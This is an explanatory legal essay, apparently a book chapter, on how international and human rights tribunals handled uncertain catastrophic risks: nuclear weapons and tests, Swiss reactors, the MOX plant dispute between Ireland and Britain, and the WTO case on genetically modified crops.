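When the danger was a future war, complainants had trouble showing that they were victims. In 1990, a group of 6,588 Dutch citizens complained about their government's plan to station 48 nuclear cruise missiles at a base near Woensdrecht, which they said would make the area a target. A 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union had cancelled the deployment before any missiles arrived, but the complaint also covered other nuclear weapons on Dutch soil.

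The UN Human Rights Committee set out its test for who counts as a victim in *E.W. et al. v. The Netherlands* (1993). A complainant must show that the state has already harmed their enjoyment of a right, or that such an effect "is imminent", for example because of an existing law or court decision. The Committee found that nuclear weapons had not presented the complainants with an existing or imminent violation "specific to each of them". It rejected the government's argument that the large number of complainants made the case a public-interest claim, because any number of people may complain together as long as each of them is a victim. It also said that the complaints procedure was not designed for public debate over matters such as disarmament.

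A second Dutch group challenged the government's position that using nuclear weapons could be lawful. The Netherlands belongs to NATO, whose strategy provides for the possible use of these weapons, and the group asked the Dutch courts to forbid the government to take part in such use. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused, partly because the International Court of Justice had not declared every use of nuclear weapons illegal in its 1996 opinion. The Supreme Court also saw no realistic threat that anyone would use them.

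In *Aalbersberg and 2,084 other Dutch citizens v. Netherlands* (2006), the UN Human Rights Committee also found the complaint inadmissible, because the complainants had not shown that the government's stance had violated each individual's right to life or was about to. They had argued that imminence must mean something different for nuclear weapons. The Committee did not answer this argument. It deserved an answer, because a nuclear exchange can begin within minutes and this complaint took almost a year to be ruled inadmissible.

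### French tests before two human rights bodies

The underground tests that New Zealand challenged at the International Court of Justice in 1995 also led to complaints from people in Tahiti. Vaihere Bordes, Noël Tauira and John Temeharo complained to the UN Human Rights Committee that July, before the first explosion. France does not accept the Committee's competence over a matter that another international body is examining or has already considered, so Tauira left the UN case to pursue one in Strasbourg, while Bordes left the Strasbourg case and continued with the one at the UN.

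Tauira and eighteen others complained about French nuclear tests to the European Commission of Human Rights, which screened applications for the European Court until a 1998 reform. Some had worked at the test site at Mururoa, and some had illnesses of unknown cause. In December 1995 the Commission declared the case inadmissible because the applicants were not victims. To qualify as victims, they had to produce convincing evidence that a violation was likely to affect them personally, and "mere suspicion or conjecture" was not enough, as European Sources Online reported. The Commission said it was not its role to judge the scientific reports they had submitted, particularly as French data appeared to show the opposite.

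Bordes and Temeharo wanted the UN Human Rights Committee to ask France to halt the tests until an independent international commission had found them safe. The Committee declined at two sessions. By the time it decided *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France* (1996), France had carried out all six explosions. The complainants' lawyer conceded that it was too early to measure the contamination, since cancers can take 10 to 30 years to develop, but argued that the Committee should weigh the risk when it examined the substance of the complaint.

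The Committee found the complaint inadmissible, without ruling on its merits, because the two complainants had not substantiated that the tests violated their rights to life and family life or posed a "real threat" to those rights. They had also warned that further explosions would crack the atolls and make an accident "of catastrophic proportions" more likely. The Committee called this claim "highly controversial even in concerned scientific circles" and said it could not determine whether it was correct.

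Scientific disagreement therefore counted against the people who feared the accident. The International Court of Justice had taken the opposite approach in 1973, when it accepted, in response to Australia's request for provisional measures, that it was enough for the evidence not to rule out harm. The Committee works from written submissions and was poorly placed to judge the geology of an atoll. But its approach favoured France, which controlled the test site and decided which scientists could visit it.

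### The Swiss reactor cases

The neighbours of two Swiss reactors asked for much less, only that a Swiss court review the plants' operating licences. They complained to Strasbourg because the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, decided on the licences itself and nobody could appeal. They relied mainly on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a court hearing in disputes over a person's civil rights.

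The first group were ten people who lived four to five kilometres from the Mühleberg plant in the canton of Berne. In 1990 its operator applied for a licence with no end date and permission to produce 10 percent more power. The neighbours objected that the plant had serious, irreparable construction defects. The Federal Council dismissed their objections, approved the increase and extended the licence to the end of 2002.

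In *Case of Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland* (1997), the European Court of Human Rights unanimously accepted the plant's ten neighbours as victims, because the Federal Council had itself found their objections admissible. It also agreed that Swiss law gave them a right to protection from nuclear risks and that their dispute with the government was genuine. But Article 6 applies only when a dispute's outcome is "directly decisive" for the right at stake. The Court held by twelve votes to eight that the outcome of this dispute was not, because the neighbours had not proved that the plant exposed them personally to a danger that was serious, specific and, "above all, imminent".

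Since then, anyone bringing a case over a feared technological accident has had to show that the danger is serious, specific and imminent. A serious danger threatens grave harm, which is easy to show for a reactor. A specific danger has to concern the applicants themselves, so a general objection to nuclear power is not enough. An imminent danger is close at hand, but the Court set no minimum probability and no period within which the accident had to be likely. The test decided whether Article 6 applied, not whether the neighbours were victims, but their complaint under Article 6 still failed.

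Judge Pettiti, joined by six of the other dissenters, objected that people should not have to prove a risk to get a hearing. They thought a genuine dispute and a likelihood of damage should be enough. Pettiti asked whether residents had to "be irradiated" before they could use a remedy. He also quoted the applicants' point that the authorities had given iodine tablets in advance only to people living closest to the plant, which suggested that officials saw a particular danger to them.

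Neighbours of a second plant, Beznau II, then tried to meet the test with better evidence. They submitted a report by the Institute for Applied Ecology in Darmstadt, Germany, which criticised, among other things, the plant's emergency cooling, power supply and fire protection. The European Commission of Human Rights split fifteen to fifteen, and its acting president used his casting vote against them. The Court also refused their request for an interim measure to keep the reactor, then shut down for maintenance, from restarting before the judgment.

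In *Case of Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights again held that Article 6 did not apply, this time by twelve votes to five. It gave weight to favourable findings by Swiss regulators and international inspectors, and found that the German report did not show an imminent danger to the applicants personally. The Court considered that the applicants were largely objecting to nuclear power itself, and that how to regulate nuclear power was "a policy decision for each Contracting State". Swiss voters had rejected a nuclear phase-out in 1990.

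The applicants had pointed out that requiring them to prove an accident was imminent before they could get a hearing was circular, because they would have to win their case before a court would take it. The five dissenting judges agreed that it was "virtually impossible to prove imminent danger" from such installations, since nobody had foreseen the catastrophes that had already happened elsewhere. They thought a Swiss court should decide whether the link between the plant and the residents was close enough. The European Court had read the safety reports itself, which was the work the applicants wanted a national court to do.

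I find the dissent more convincing on this point.

The majority worried that anyone could take nuclear policy to court, but Swiss law already prevented that. The Federal Council had turned away objectors in Austria because the plant did not expose them to a significantly higher risk than the general population. A Swiss judge could have applied the same limit.

Swiss law later gave neighbours access to a court. In 2012 the Federal Administrative Court ruled in favour of residents near Mühleberg and limited the plant's licence to mid-2013, but the Federal Supreme Court reversed the ruling a year later. The operator closed Mühleberg in 2019 for commercial reasons.

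### Concentrated and widely spread risks

Two hypothetical cases with invented figures show how the victim test treats risks of different sizes. In the first, a plant has a 1-in-100 chance each year of an accident that would kill all 50 of its neighbours. In the second, a technology has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of killing all eight billion people on Earth.

| | Plant with 50 neighbours | Technology that threatens everyone |
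|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk to each person | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5 | 8,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 80,000 |
| Likely result of the victim test | Admitted, if they can prove the risk | Not admitted |

The second danger has 160,000 times as many expected deaths, but the 50 neighbours have the stronger case because the test is based on the risk to each applicant. A neighbour's yearly risk is a thousand times higher than a person's in the second case, and adds up to almost 10 percent over ten years. Even the neighbours might fail if judges applied the Swiss decisions strictly, since an accident remains unlikely in any given year. In the second case, each person's risk is lower than the risk of dying in a road accident in nearly every country, and nothing distinguishes one applicant from the rest.

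This result can reasonably be defended on the ground that fifty neighbours need a court because they can easily lose a vote, while voters facing a danger to everyone can elect a government that will stop it. The Swiss government argued along these lines, and it had a good case because Switzerland had held several referendums on nuclear power. The defence is much weaker when most of the people at risk live abroad or are not yet born. The European Court later relaxed its rules for associations in climate cases, but the nuclear applicants did not have that option.

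### General Comment 36

The UN Human Rights Committee took a broader view of the right to life in General Comment 36, adopted in October 2018. General comments explain how the Committee interprets the treaty. Under this one, the duty to protect life extends to reasonably foreseeable threats, and a state can violate the right even if nobody dies. Foreseeability is a much easier standard to meet than imminence, since a reactor accident or a nuclear war can be foreseeable for decades.

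The comment also states that the threat or use of weapons of mass destruction "is incompatible with respect for the right to life" and may be an international crime (quoted in Basel Peace Office, 2021). States must not develop, test or stockpile these weapons, and must provide reparation to people whose right to life has been harmed by their testing or use. The Committee also holds that states should not develop and operate autonomous weapons unless it is established that their use conforms with the right to life.

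Campaigners have used the comment mainly outside the complaints procedure. Basel Peace Office and other organisations cited it in submissions to the Committee about the nuclear policies of North Korea and Iceland. The Dutch peace organisation PAX relied on it in a UN review of the Netherlands' human rights record, calling for the removal of all nuclear weapons from Dutch territory. Those who make such submissions need not be victims, but they cannot obtain a decision in an individual's favour this way.

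A complainant can use a general comment to support the argument that a state has violated the right to life. But a general comment does not bind states as a treaty does, and it cannot remove the requirement to be a victim, which comes from the Optional Protocol that created the complaints procedure. In 1984 the Committee had already written, in General Comment 14, that the production, testing and possession of nuclear weapons "should be prohibited and recognized as crimes against humanity". Both Dutch groups and the Tahitian complainants invoked that comment in the earlier nuclear cases, but none of them qualified as victims. The Committee repeated its warning about nuclear weapons in the decision that declared the Tahitian complaint inadmissible.

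A new complainant could argue that the Committee should now read the victim requirement in light of General Comment 36, so that a foreseeable threat is enough to make someone a victim. The Committee is free to accept this, because it is not strictly bound by its earlier decisions. Even then, complainants could use the argument against only two of the nine states with nuclear weapons, France and Russia, because the others have not accepted the Committee's procedure for individual complaints.

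## The MOX plant dispute between Ireland and the United Kingdom

Ireland got a hearing over a British nuclear plant much more easily than the Swiss and Tahitian applicants did in their cases. Ireland and the United Kingdom shared a sea and had joined the same treaties, so Ireland did not have to show that any particular person was in danger. Under those treaties, the United Kingdom had also agreed in advance to arbitration. Ireland began two arbitrations in 2001. When the second closed in 2008, no court had decided whether the United Kingdom had taken enough care.

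### The plant at Sellafield

Sellafield is a nuclear site on the coast of north-west England, facing Ireland across the Irish Sea. Its MOX plant was meant to make mixed oxide (MOX) fuel by combining plutonium oxide recovered from spent reactor fuel with uranium oxide. Most of the plutonium would come from THORP, a neighbouring plant that reprocessed spent fuel from Britain and abroad. British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), a state-owned company, ran both plants. It finished building the MOX plant in 1996, but the authorities took another five years and five public consultations to approve its operation. The process stalled in 1999, when BNFL discovered that someone had falsified measurements of fuel pellets at its MOX demonstration facility.

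Ireland feared the small but certain discharges of radioactive waste into the Irish Sea from routine operations, as well as accidents and attacks, which were unlikely but could be far worse. Britain approved the plant on 3 October 2001, three weeks after the attacks of 11 September. Ireland complained that Britain had not properly assessed the risk of a terrorist attack on the plant or on the ships that would serve it, and that the environmental statement dated from 1993. Ireland also expected the plant to bring THORP more business and so increase THORP's discharges.

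The official assessments favoured Britain. In February 1997 the European Commission, the EU's executive, concluded that neither normal operation nor an accident at the plant was liable to cause contamination significant for health in another member state. The nearest point in Ireland was 184 kilometres from it. But the Commission had considered only accidents of the type and size described in the data Britain gave it.

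Four international bodies then dealt with parts of the dispute, partly at the same time:

| Forum | Years | What it had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrators under the OSPAR Convention | 2001–2003 | Whether Britain had to show Ireland the unpublished parts of two reports |
| International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) | 2001 | Whether to stop the plant until a second group of arbitrators could take over |
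| Arbitrators under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | 2001–2008 | Whether Britain had failed to protect the Irish Sea, assess the risks and cooperate with Ireland |
| European Court of Justice | 2003–2006 | Whether Ireland had broken EU law by suing in the third forum |

### The unpublished reports

Under European nuclear law, a government may approve a new activity that exposes people to radiation only if its benefits justify the harm to health. The British authorities therefore had two consulting firms examine BNFL's business case for the MOX plant, and published the firms' reports without the passages they considered commercially sensitive. Ireland argued that nobody could judge the benefits without those passages. In June 2001 it demanded them under the OSPAR Convention, a 1992 treaty on the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic.

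The missing passages fell into fourteen categories, including the plant's capacity, expected sales, the price of the fuel, whether customers had signed firm contracts, and the likely number of shipments. Article 9 of the Convention gives access to information on the state of the sea and on activities "adversely affecting or likely to affect it". Ireland argued that the plant would not be approved without the economic case and could not make discharges without approval, so the reports concerned an activity that affected the sea.

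Two of the three arbitrators rejected this in July 2003, in the award that the United Nations published as *Dispute Concerning Access to Information Under Article 9 of the OSPAR Convention* (2003). They found that none of the fourteen categories was information about the state of the sea, and that Ireland had not shown a likely adverse effect on it. That reasoning is sensible for prices and sales figures but less convincing for the shipments, because their number and the arrangements for them partly determine the risk of an accident or attack at sea. The arbitrators did not decide whether Britain could have withheld those details as confidential.

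Ireland did win one point of principle. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *OSPAR Arbitration (Ireland v. United Kingdom)*, the tribunal held that the treaty requires a government to hand over information that falls under Article 9, not merely to set up a procedure for requesting it.

### The order of December 2001

Ireland began its main case, an arbitration under the law of the sea convention, on 25 October 2001. Appointing arbitrators takes months, and BNFL planned to start the plant around 20 December. The convention allows ITLOS, a standing court in Hamburg, to order provisional measures until the arbitrators take over. Ireland asked ITLOS to suspend the plant's authorisation and halt all related shipments of radioactive material.

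ITLOS can make such an order only if the situation is urgent, meaning that someone is likely to prejudice a party's rights or seriously harm the marine environment before the arbitrators are in place.

Ireland argued that discharges would begin once plutonium entered the plant, that their consequences would be irreversible, and that starting the plant was itself a nearly irreversible step. It also argued that the precautionary principle required Britain to prove that the plant would do no harm, and that the judges could also use the principle to assess urgency. Britain replied that any risk of pollution was "infinitesimally small", and that the plant could be shut down, though with technical and financial difficulty. It considered the principle irrelevant because Ireland had supplied no proof of serious harm.

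At the hearing, Britain also promised that starting the plant would cause no additional sea transports of radioactive material to or from Sellafield. It said that BNFL would export no MOX fuel before October 2002, and that until then THORP would import no spent fuel under contracts for conversion at the MOX plant.

In *The MOX Plant Case* (2001), ITLOS recorded these promises and then found, in a single sentence without further explanation, that the situation was not urgent enough for the measures Ireland wanted "in the short period before the constitution" of the arbitral tribunal. The promises had removed most of the shipping risk for the time being, and the period was short, since the arbitrators took over in February 2002.

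Almost any accident risk looks small over a short period. Suppose a plant has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident each year (an invented figure). Over the roughly ten weeks until arbitrators take over, the chance is only about 1 in 5,000. A judge who looks at one such period at a time may never find a steady risk urgent, however large it becomes over the plant's lifetime. Ireland's better argument was that the irreversible step, putting plutonium into the plant, would happen before the arbitrators took over. The judges recorded that argument and Britain's reply in their order but did not decide between them.

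ITLOS nevertheless ordered something that neither side had requested, which its rules allow. It called the duty to cooperate "a fundamental principle in the prevention of pollution of the marine environment", under both the convention and general international law, and held that this duty gives states rights that provisional measures can protect. In its view "prudence and caution" required the two countries to exchange information about the plant's risks and find ways to deal with them. The judges unanimously ordered Ireland and Britain to start consultations at once in order to:

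- exchange further information about the plant's possible consequences for the Irish Sea
- monitor its risks or effects there
- devise measures, as appropriate, to prevent pollution

Both governments had to submit a first report by 17 December, three days before the planned start.

The words "prudence and caution" let the judges act on an uncertain danger without deciding whether the precautionary principle bound Britain or shifted the burden of proof to it. The judges also did not need to find that the plant was dangerous. A claimant who wants to stop a plant has to show that serious harm is likely soon, but Ireland needed only a right to be consulted in order to obtain consultations, and that right would lose much of its value once the plant was running. The effect on the defendant probably mattered as well, because judges who doubt the evidence are more willing to make a government share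 documents than close a factory.

Some people on Ireland's side read more into the order. In a separate opinion attached to the ITLOS order, a judge asked whether Britain could now disregard its duty to cooperate without risking liability. Greenpeace, which was challenging the plant's approval in the English courts with Friends of the Earth, titled its press release *United Nations tribunal judgement should stop UK plutonium MOX plant*. The English challenge failed on appeal, and the order did not stop BNFL from bringing the first plutonium into the plant later that month.

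### What Ireland gained

When the arbitrators heard both governments in The Hague in June 2003, Ireland asked for new provisional measures. It wanted an end to liquid discharges from the MOX plant and a cap on THORP's discharges at 2002 levels. It also sought a long list of information, including monthly discharge figures, accident reports and security reassessments made since September 2001.

In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The MOX Plant Case, Order N° 3* (2003), the arbitrators refused to restrict discharges. The short time frame that ITLOS considered in 2001 cannot explain this second refusal, because the arbitrators had far more evidence and were considering the whole period until a final decision. Ireland's case on routine discharges was weak because the convention requires serious harm, and Ireland's attorney general had accepted at the hearing that the level from the MOX plant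 was "not of a significant magnitude". The arbitrators also remarked that Ireland could have come to them earlier if it was dissatisfied, as they had been in place since February 2002.

Ireland did better on cooperation. It acknowledged some improvement since the 2001 order, and the arbitrators agreed that the two governments were consulting each other more, though not always promptly or effectively. They kept the order in force, recommended secure arrangements between the governments for coordinating the many agencies involved, and required regular reports. They also recorded a British statement that no further reprocessing at THORP would be authorised without a consultation open to Ireland.

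The two governments submitted six joint reports between November 2003 and May 2006. In November 2006 Britain wrote that cooperation on nuclear energy and radiation protection had continued to grow "with beneficial outcomes", according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The MOX Plant Case, Order N° 5* (2007). Britain had an obvious interest in saying so, but Ireland had acknowledged progress too. Ireland had therefore obtained regular consultation and several recorded promises from a government that had refused its earlier requests for the reports, but no limit on what the plant could do. The 1973 order against France had much stronger terms, but France ignored it.

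### Why the arbitrators stopped

By 2003 the arbitrators were unsure whether they had jurisdiction. Ireland and Britain were both members of the European Community, the part of the EU that had joined the law of the sea convention alongside its member states. Article 292 of the Community's founding treaty barred members from taking disputes about Community law to any outside court. The convention's own dispute procedures do not apply when the parties have agreed on another procedure that leads to a binding decision.

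Britain had raised this objection in 2001. ITLOS answered that similar duties in different treaties exist separately, so a dispute about the law of the sea convention could go to the tribunals it provides for. This was enough for provisional measures, but the arbitrators needed greater certainty before giving a final judgment.

On 15 May 2003, the European Commission told the European Parliament that it was considering legal action against Ireland. The arbitrators learned of this five days before their hearings began. Both governments accepted that the arbitration would have no legal basis if the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that it had exclusive jurisdiction over the whole convention. The arbitrators saw a danger of two final and contradictory judgments on the same question. They suspended the case out of "mutual respect and comity", the consideration that courts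 owe one another. In November, at Ireland's request, they extended the suspension until the European Court had ruled, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The MOX Plant Case, Order N° 4* (2003) records.

The arbitrators had considered going ahead with any claims that clearly fell outside Community law, but neither they nor the two governments could say for certain which claims those were.

### Ireland in breach

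The Commission sued Ireland in October 2003. Britain joined the case on the Commission's side and Sweden on Ireland's. Ireland argued that Community environmental law set only minimum standards, leaving member states free to seek stricter protection elsewhere, and contained no rules on discharging radioactive substances into the sea.

In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (2006), the European Court of Justice ruled against Ireland on every main point. It found that Community measures "very largely" regulated the matters Ireland had raised. The existence of these rules, even if they were only minimum standards, was enough to make the relevant parts of the law of the sea convention part of Community law, so only the European Court could decide disputes about them between member states. Ireland had committed a further breach by asking the arbitrators to take Community directives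 into account, and another by not informing and consulting Community institutions before it sued.

The judges of the European Court of Justice were protecting what their Advocate General, an independent legal adviser to the court, called a "jurisdictional monopoly". If arbitrators could interpret Community law in disputes between members, the same rule might come to mean different things in different places. The ruling surprised many lawyers. The case note *MOX Plant Dispute* (2006) observes that Article 292 had gone almost unnoticed for fifty years. But Commission officials had warned Ireland on 8 October 2001, when they asked it to suspend the OSPAR case because they believed the dispute belonged in the European Court. Ireland began the larger arbitration seventeen days later.

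Ireland's environment minister, Dick Roche, said the country could now go directly to the European Court, but the government had no immediate plans to do so, as The Irish Times reported in *Ireland acted 'illegally' by bringing Sellafield case to UN*. Ireland withdrew its claim in February 2007. The arbitrators closed the case on 6 June 2008 and left each side to pay its own legal costs, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The MOX Plant Case, Order N° 6* (2008).

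Ireland spent seven years in litigation without anyone assessing the plant's risks as a whole. The OSPAR arbitrators looked at categories of business information. ITLOS considered only the weeks before the next tribunal took over. That tribunal provisionally assessed routine discharges, and the European Court dealt with Ireland's conduct. None of the four forums produced an independent estimate of the danger closest to a catastrophe, an accident or attack that released a large amount of radioactive material.

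Ireland was partly responsible for this. After 2006 it could have sued Britain in the European Court of Justice, which could have applied the law of the sea convention, the environmental directives and European nuclear law together. But a government has to know which court can hear its case before it sues, and in 2001 ITLOS and the European Commission disagreed about that. Such uncertainty benefits a defendant, which can keep operating its plant while judges decide which court should hear the case. This particular obstacle no longer exists between Ireland and Britain because Britain has left the EU.

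### How the plant's story ended

The MOX plant failed commercially. BNFL had designed it to make 120 tonnes of fuel a year, but it produced only about five tonnes in its first five years. In August 2011 the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body that had taken over the site, announced that the plant would close. The Fukushima disaster that March had shut down reactors in Japan, where the plant's main remaining customers were. Ireland had been right to want a closer look at the economic case, since Britain had refused to show it information that included the plant's capacity, expected sales and firm contracts.

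The large release that Ireland feared did not happen, but that is only weak evidence about how likely it was. In 2005 operators at THORP discovered that some 83,000 litres of dissolved nuclear fuel had leaked unnoticed from a broken pipe over several months. A sealed chamber contained the liquid, and none of it reached the sea. THORP stopped reprocessing in 2018. About 140 tonnes of civil plutonium remain in storage, nearly all of it at Sellafield, and in January 2025 the British government decided to convert it into a stable form for burial instead of making it into fuel.

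## Genetically modified crops at the World Trade Organization

In May 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) that the EU had stopped approving genetically modified crops. These three countries exported the technology and were challenging the regulator that was delaying it, unlike Ireland, which had gone to court because it feared a technology.

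The complaining governments got a hearing without difficulty. Every government that joins the WTO accepts its dispute procedure in advance, including the United States and China, which do not accept the ICJ's optional clause. A complaining government also does not have to show a special injury. In 1997 the Appellate Body, which hears WTO appeals, let the United States challenge the EU's banana rules although it grew hardly any bananas. But the WTO agreements limit how governments restrict trade, and do not oblige them to restrict dangerous products. A country that fears a foreign technology can therefore defend its own import ban at the WTO but cannot make the other country regulate the technology there.

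### The standstill in Europe

A company needed EU approval before it could sell or plant a modified crop. Scientific committees assessed the product, and the member states then voted on it. In June 1999 five governments declared that they would block new approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing modified products. The EU approved no new modified crop between October 1998 and May 2004. It never formally decided to stop, and it told the WTO panel that no moratorium existed. Six member states also banned crops that the EU had already approved.

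The exporters worried about the moratorium's effects outside Europe as well as their European sales. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States told the panel that the moratorium had contributed to developing countries' decisions to restrict modified crops. The EU replied that it was defending every government's right to assess such products carefully before they reach the market.

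### When a government may restrict a product under uncertainty

The outcome of the case depended on the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures* (SPS Agreement). It covers measures against pests, diseases, toxins and similar hazards to people, animals and plants. A government may choose how much protection it wants, even zero risk, but it has to justify the restrictions it uses to achieve it.

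Under the general rule in Article 2.2, a government may apply a restriction only as far as necessary to protect life or health, must base it on scientific principles, and may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence". Article 5.1 adds that the restriction must rest on a risk assessment. For a hazard in food, this means evaluating the potential for harm to health. For a pest or disease, it also means evaluating how likely it is to enter the country and spread.

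In *EC–Hormones* (1998), the Appellate Body explained what counts as a risk assessment. The EU had banned beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the United States and Canada challenged the ban. The EU lost because its studies dealt with the cancer risk of hormones in general and not with residues in meat. But under the ruling, regulators do not have to put a number on the risk or show that it exceeds some minimum, and they may follow a minority of qualified scientists against the mainstream. They cannot rely on what the Appellate Body called theoretical uncertainty, the doubt that always remains because science can never prove a product perfectly safe. The EU kept the ban, and starting in 1999 the United States and Canada imposed extra tariffs on its exports.

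Article 5.7 covers products that nobody can assess properly yet. It allows a provisional restriction on four conditions, all of which the government must meet:

1. The relevant scientific evidence is insufficient.
2. The government bases the restriction on the pertinent information that is available.
3. It seeks the further information needed for a more objective assessment.
4. It reviews the restriction within a reasonable time.

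*SPS Provisional Measures* (Lang 2008) treats Article 5.7 as a qualified exemption from Article 2.2. Most arguments about it concern the first condition, that scientific evidence is insufficient. In a 2003 dispute over American apples, the Appellate Body held that evidence is insufficient when it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, not merely when it leaves scientists uncertain. In 2008, when the hormone dispute returned, it added that once-sufficient evidence can become insufficient if new research calls earlier conclusions into question. An international standard for the product does not rule out a provisional restriction if the government wants more protection than the standard gives.

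Suppose a company develops a potato containing a new protein, and no one has studied whether the protein causes allergies. Under Article 5.7, a government may suspend imports based on what is known about similar proteins, provided that it commissions studies and reviews the suspension when they are finished. If good studies exist and the government is simply more worried than the scientists who conducted them, it cannot rely on Article 5.7. It then needs a risk assessment that supports the ban, perhaps one by dissenting scientists.

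A catastrophic risk of unknown probability could fit Article 5.7 quite well, since the missing probability is often why nobody can complete the assessment. The government would still need some pertinent information pointing to a danger, and it could not treat the ban as permanent.

Scholars disagree about whether these rules put too much weight on science. *The Sanitary and Phytosanitary Agreement of the World Trade Organization* (Islam, 2021) argues that the agreement treats scientific evidence as conclusive and ignores its inherent limits. *Disciplining Health Regulations through the World Trade Organization’s Agreement* (Prévost) presents the same requirements as elements of the rule of law that stop governments from passing off protectionism as health policy. Requiring evidence is reasonable for a crop that farmers have grown for years, but the requirement is harder to meet for a technology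 whose first serious accident might also be its worst.

### What the panel decided

The panel issued its reports in September 2006. *European Communities—Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (Bodansky and Lester, 2007) describes them as by far the longest in WTO history. The panel found that a general moratorium had existed from June 1999 to August 2003, when the panel's mandate began. It concluded that the EU had therefore broken Article 8 of the SPS Agreement and an annex to it, which require governments to complete approval procedures without "undue delay". According to the WTO's summary (2006), the panel also found undue delay for 24 of the 27 products in the complaints.

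The panel treated the moratorium as a decision to postpone decisions, which is a matter of procedure. Articles 2.2 and 5.1 therefore did not apply, and the panel did not ask whether a risk assessment supported the moratorium. The EU had argued that the science was still developing and that it needed better legislation first. The panel answered that a regulator in this position can still reject a product, or approve it for a limited time or under conditions. A government that openly refuses approval therefore has to produce a risk assessment or meet the conditions of Article 5.7, while a government that postpones its decision has to justify the delay.

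The panel ruled against the national bans for a different reason. The EU's scientific committees had assessed the crops favourably, and nothing the six governments submitted had changed their minds. According to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*, the panel reasoned that these assessments showed the evidence was sufficient, so the governments could not use Article 5.7. None of the documents the governments relied on amounted to a risk assessment that supported a ban, so the bans broke Articles 5.1 and 2.2.

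The panel expressly did not examine whether modified crops are safe. It also did not examine the EU's right to require approval before sale, as *From 800 pages to 1* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2006) pointed out when the interim report leaked. Supporters of modified crops who presented the ruling as a scientific verdict were wrong.

The EU lost the case and did not appeal. In January 2008 the United States reserved its right to retaliate but held off while the two sides talked, according to the Congressional Research Service (2010). Canada settled in 2009 and Argentina in 2010, both in exchange for a regular dialogue on agricultural biotechnology (European Commission, *EU and Argentina settle WTO case on Genetically Modified Organisms*, 2010). Approvals had resumed by then, mostly for imported food and animal feed. In 2015 the EU changed its law so that member states could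 forbid the planting of approved crops on grounds other than safety, such as land use or farm policy, and more than half of them did. European farmers still grow almost no modified crops.

### Experts, companies and outside groups

Under the SPS Agreement, panels should seek expert advice in scientific disputes. The EU asked for experts. The exporters objected that they accepted the findings of the EU's own committees, so the panel did not need experts. The panel sided with the EU, and its reports, published as the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), describe how it chose the experts. International organisations named 30 candidates and the parties another 70. Each side could object to any of them, and many dropped out because they had worked for a party or on the approvals. Six specialists from universities, research institutes and a food regulator answered 114 questions in writing, without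 knowing who the others were until all had replied. They then met the panel and the parties for two days.

The UN Human Rights Committee had no comparable experts when it called the danger at Mururoa too controversial to judge. But the WTO panel asked its experts narrower questions than how large a danger was. It asked whether regulators had scientific grounds for requesting more data, and whether the documents behind the national bans met the standards for risk assessment. It also asked whether modified crops posed different risks from comparable conventional products, but made no finding on that. The panel took more than two years from the appointment of its members, although panels normally have about six months.

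Only governments can be parties in a WTO dispute. A seed company that wants to challenge a ban has to persuade its government to bring the case, and large industries are good at this. In the later dispute over Mexican maize, the US Department of Agriculture said it had worked with "industry stakeholders for almost four years". Consumers and environmental groups can lobby their governments too, but their government is more likely to be the defendant, and it alone decides which arguments to make.

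People outside a dispute may send the panel a written submission called an *amicus curiae* brief. This panel received three. One came from five university professors, including Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard, who studies how governments use science. The other two came from coalitions that included Greenpeace International and Friends of the Earth. A panel may consider such briefs or reject them. This panel put all three on the record but "did not find it necessary" to take them into account, and gave no reason.

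### Whether precaution is general international law

The EU invoked the precautionary principle as a defence, whereas New Zealand and Ireland had invoked it to stop another country's activity. The EU argued that the principle had become a general rule of international law, so the panel had to interpret the SPS Agreement in light of it. As evidence it cited the 1982 World Charter for Nature, the Rio Declaration, the treaties on climate and biodiversity, and national laws from Australia to Switzerland. The United States, which preferred to speak of a precautionary "approach", answered that the principle has no agreed wording. For a rule to become customary international law, which binds states without a treaty, states must follow it consistently and believe that the law requires them to. The United States argued that states can do neither if nobody can say what the rule is.

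The EU had tried the same argument in *EC–Hormones*. The Appellate Body considered it "unnecessary, and probably imprudent" to settle the precautionary principle's status. It did say that Article 5.7 reflects the principle and that panels should remember that responsible governments act with prudence where lives are at stake, but it found that the principle cannot justify a measure that breaks the agreement. In 2006 the panel noted that no international court had yet clearly recognised the principle as general law, and it also left the question of its status unsettled.

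The panel's response to a second argument may matter more for new technologies. The EU relied on the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a 2000 treaty that lets an importing country refuse modified organisms despite scientific uncertainty. None of the three exporters had ratified it. The panel held that it had to take account of other treaties only if they bound all WTO members, although it could consult those that did not for the ordinary meaning of words. On that view, a country can largely prevent a safety treaty from affecting its trade disputes by not joining it.

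The most favourable statement for the precautionary principle came in February 2011 from the Seabed Disputes Chamber, which is part of ITLOS. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, had asked it for an advisory opinion on the duties of states that sponsor mining companies. The judges wrote that the many treaties containing the precautionary approach had begun "a trend towards making this approach part of customary international law". They also treated precaution as part of a sponsoring state's due diligence, so the state must act where the evidence is insufficient but there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The trend falls short of established custom, but a claimant can already rely on the due diligence point because due diligence is an accepted duty.

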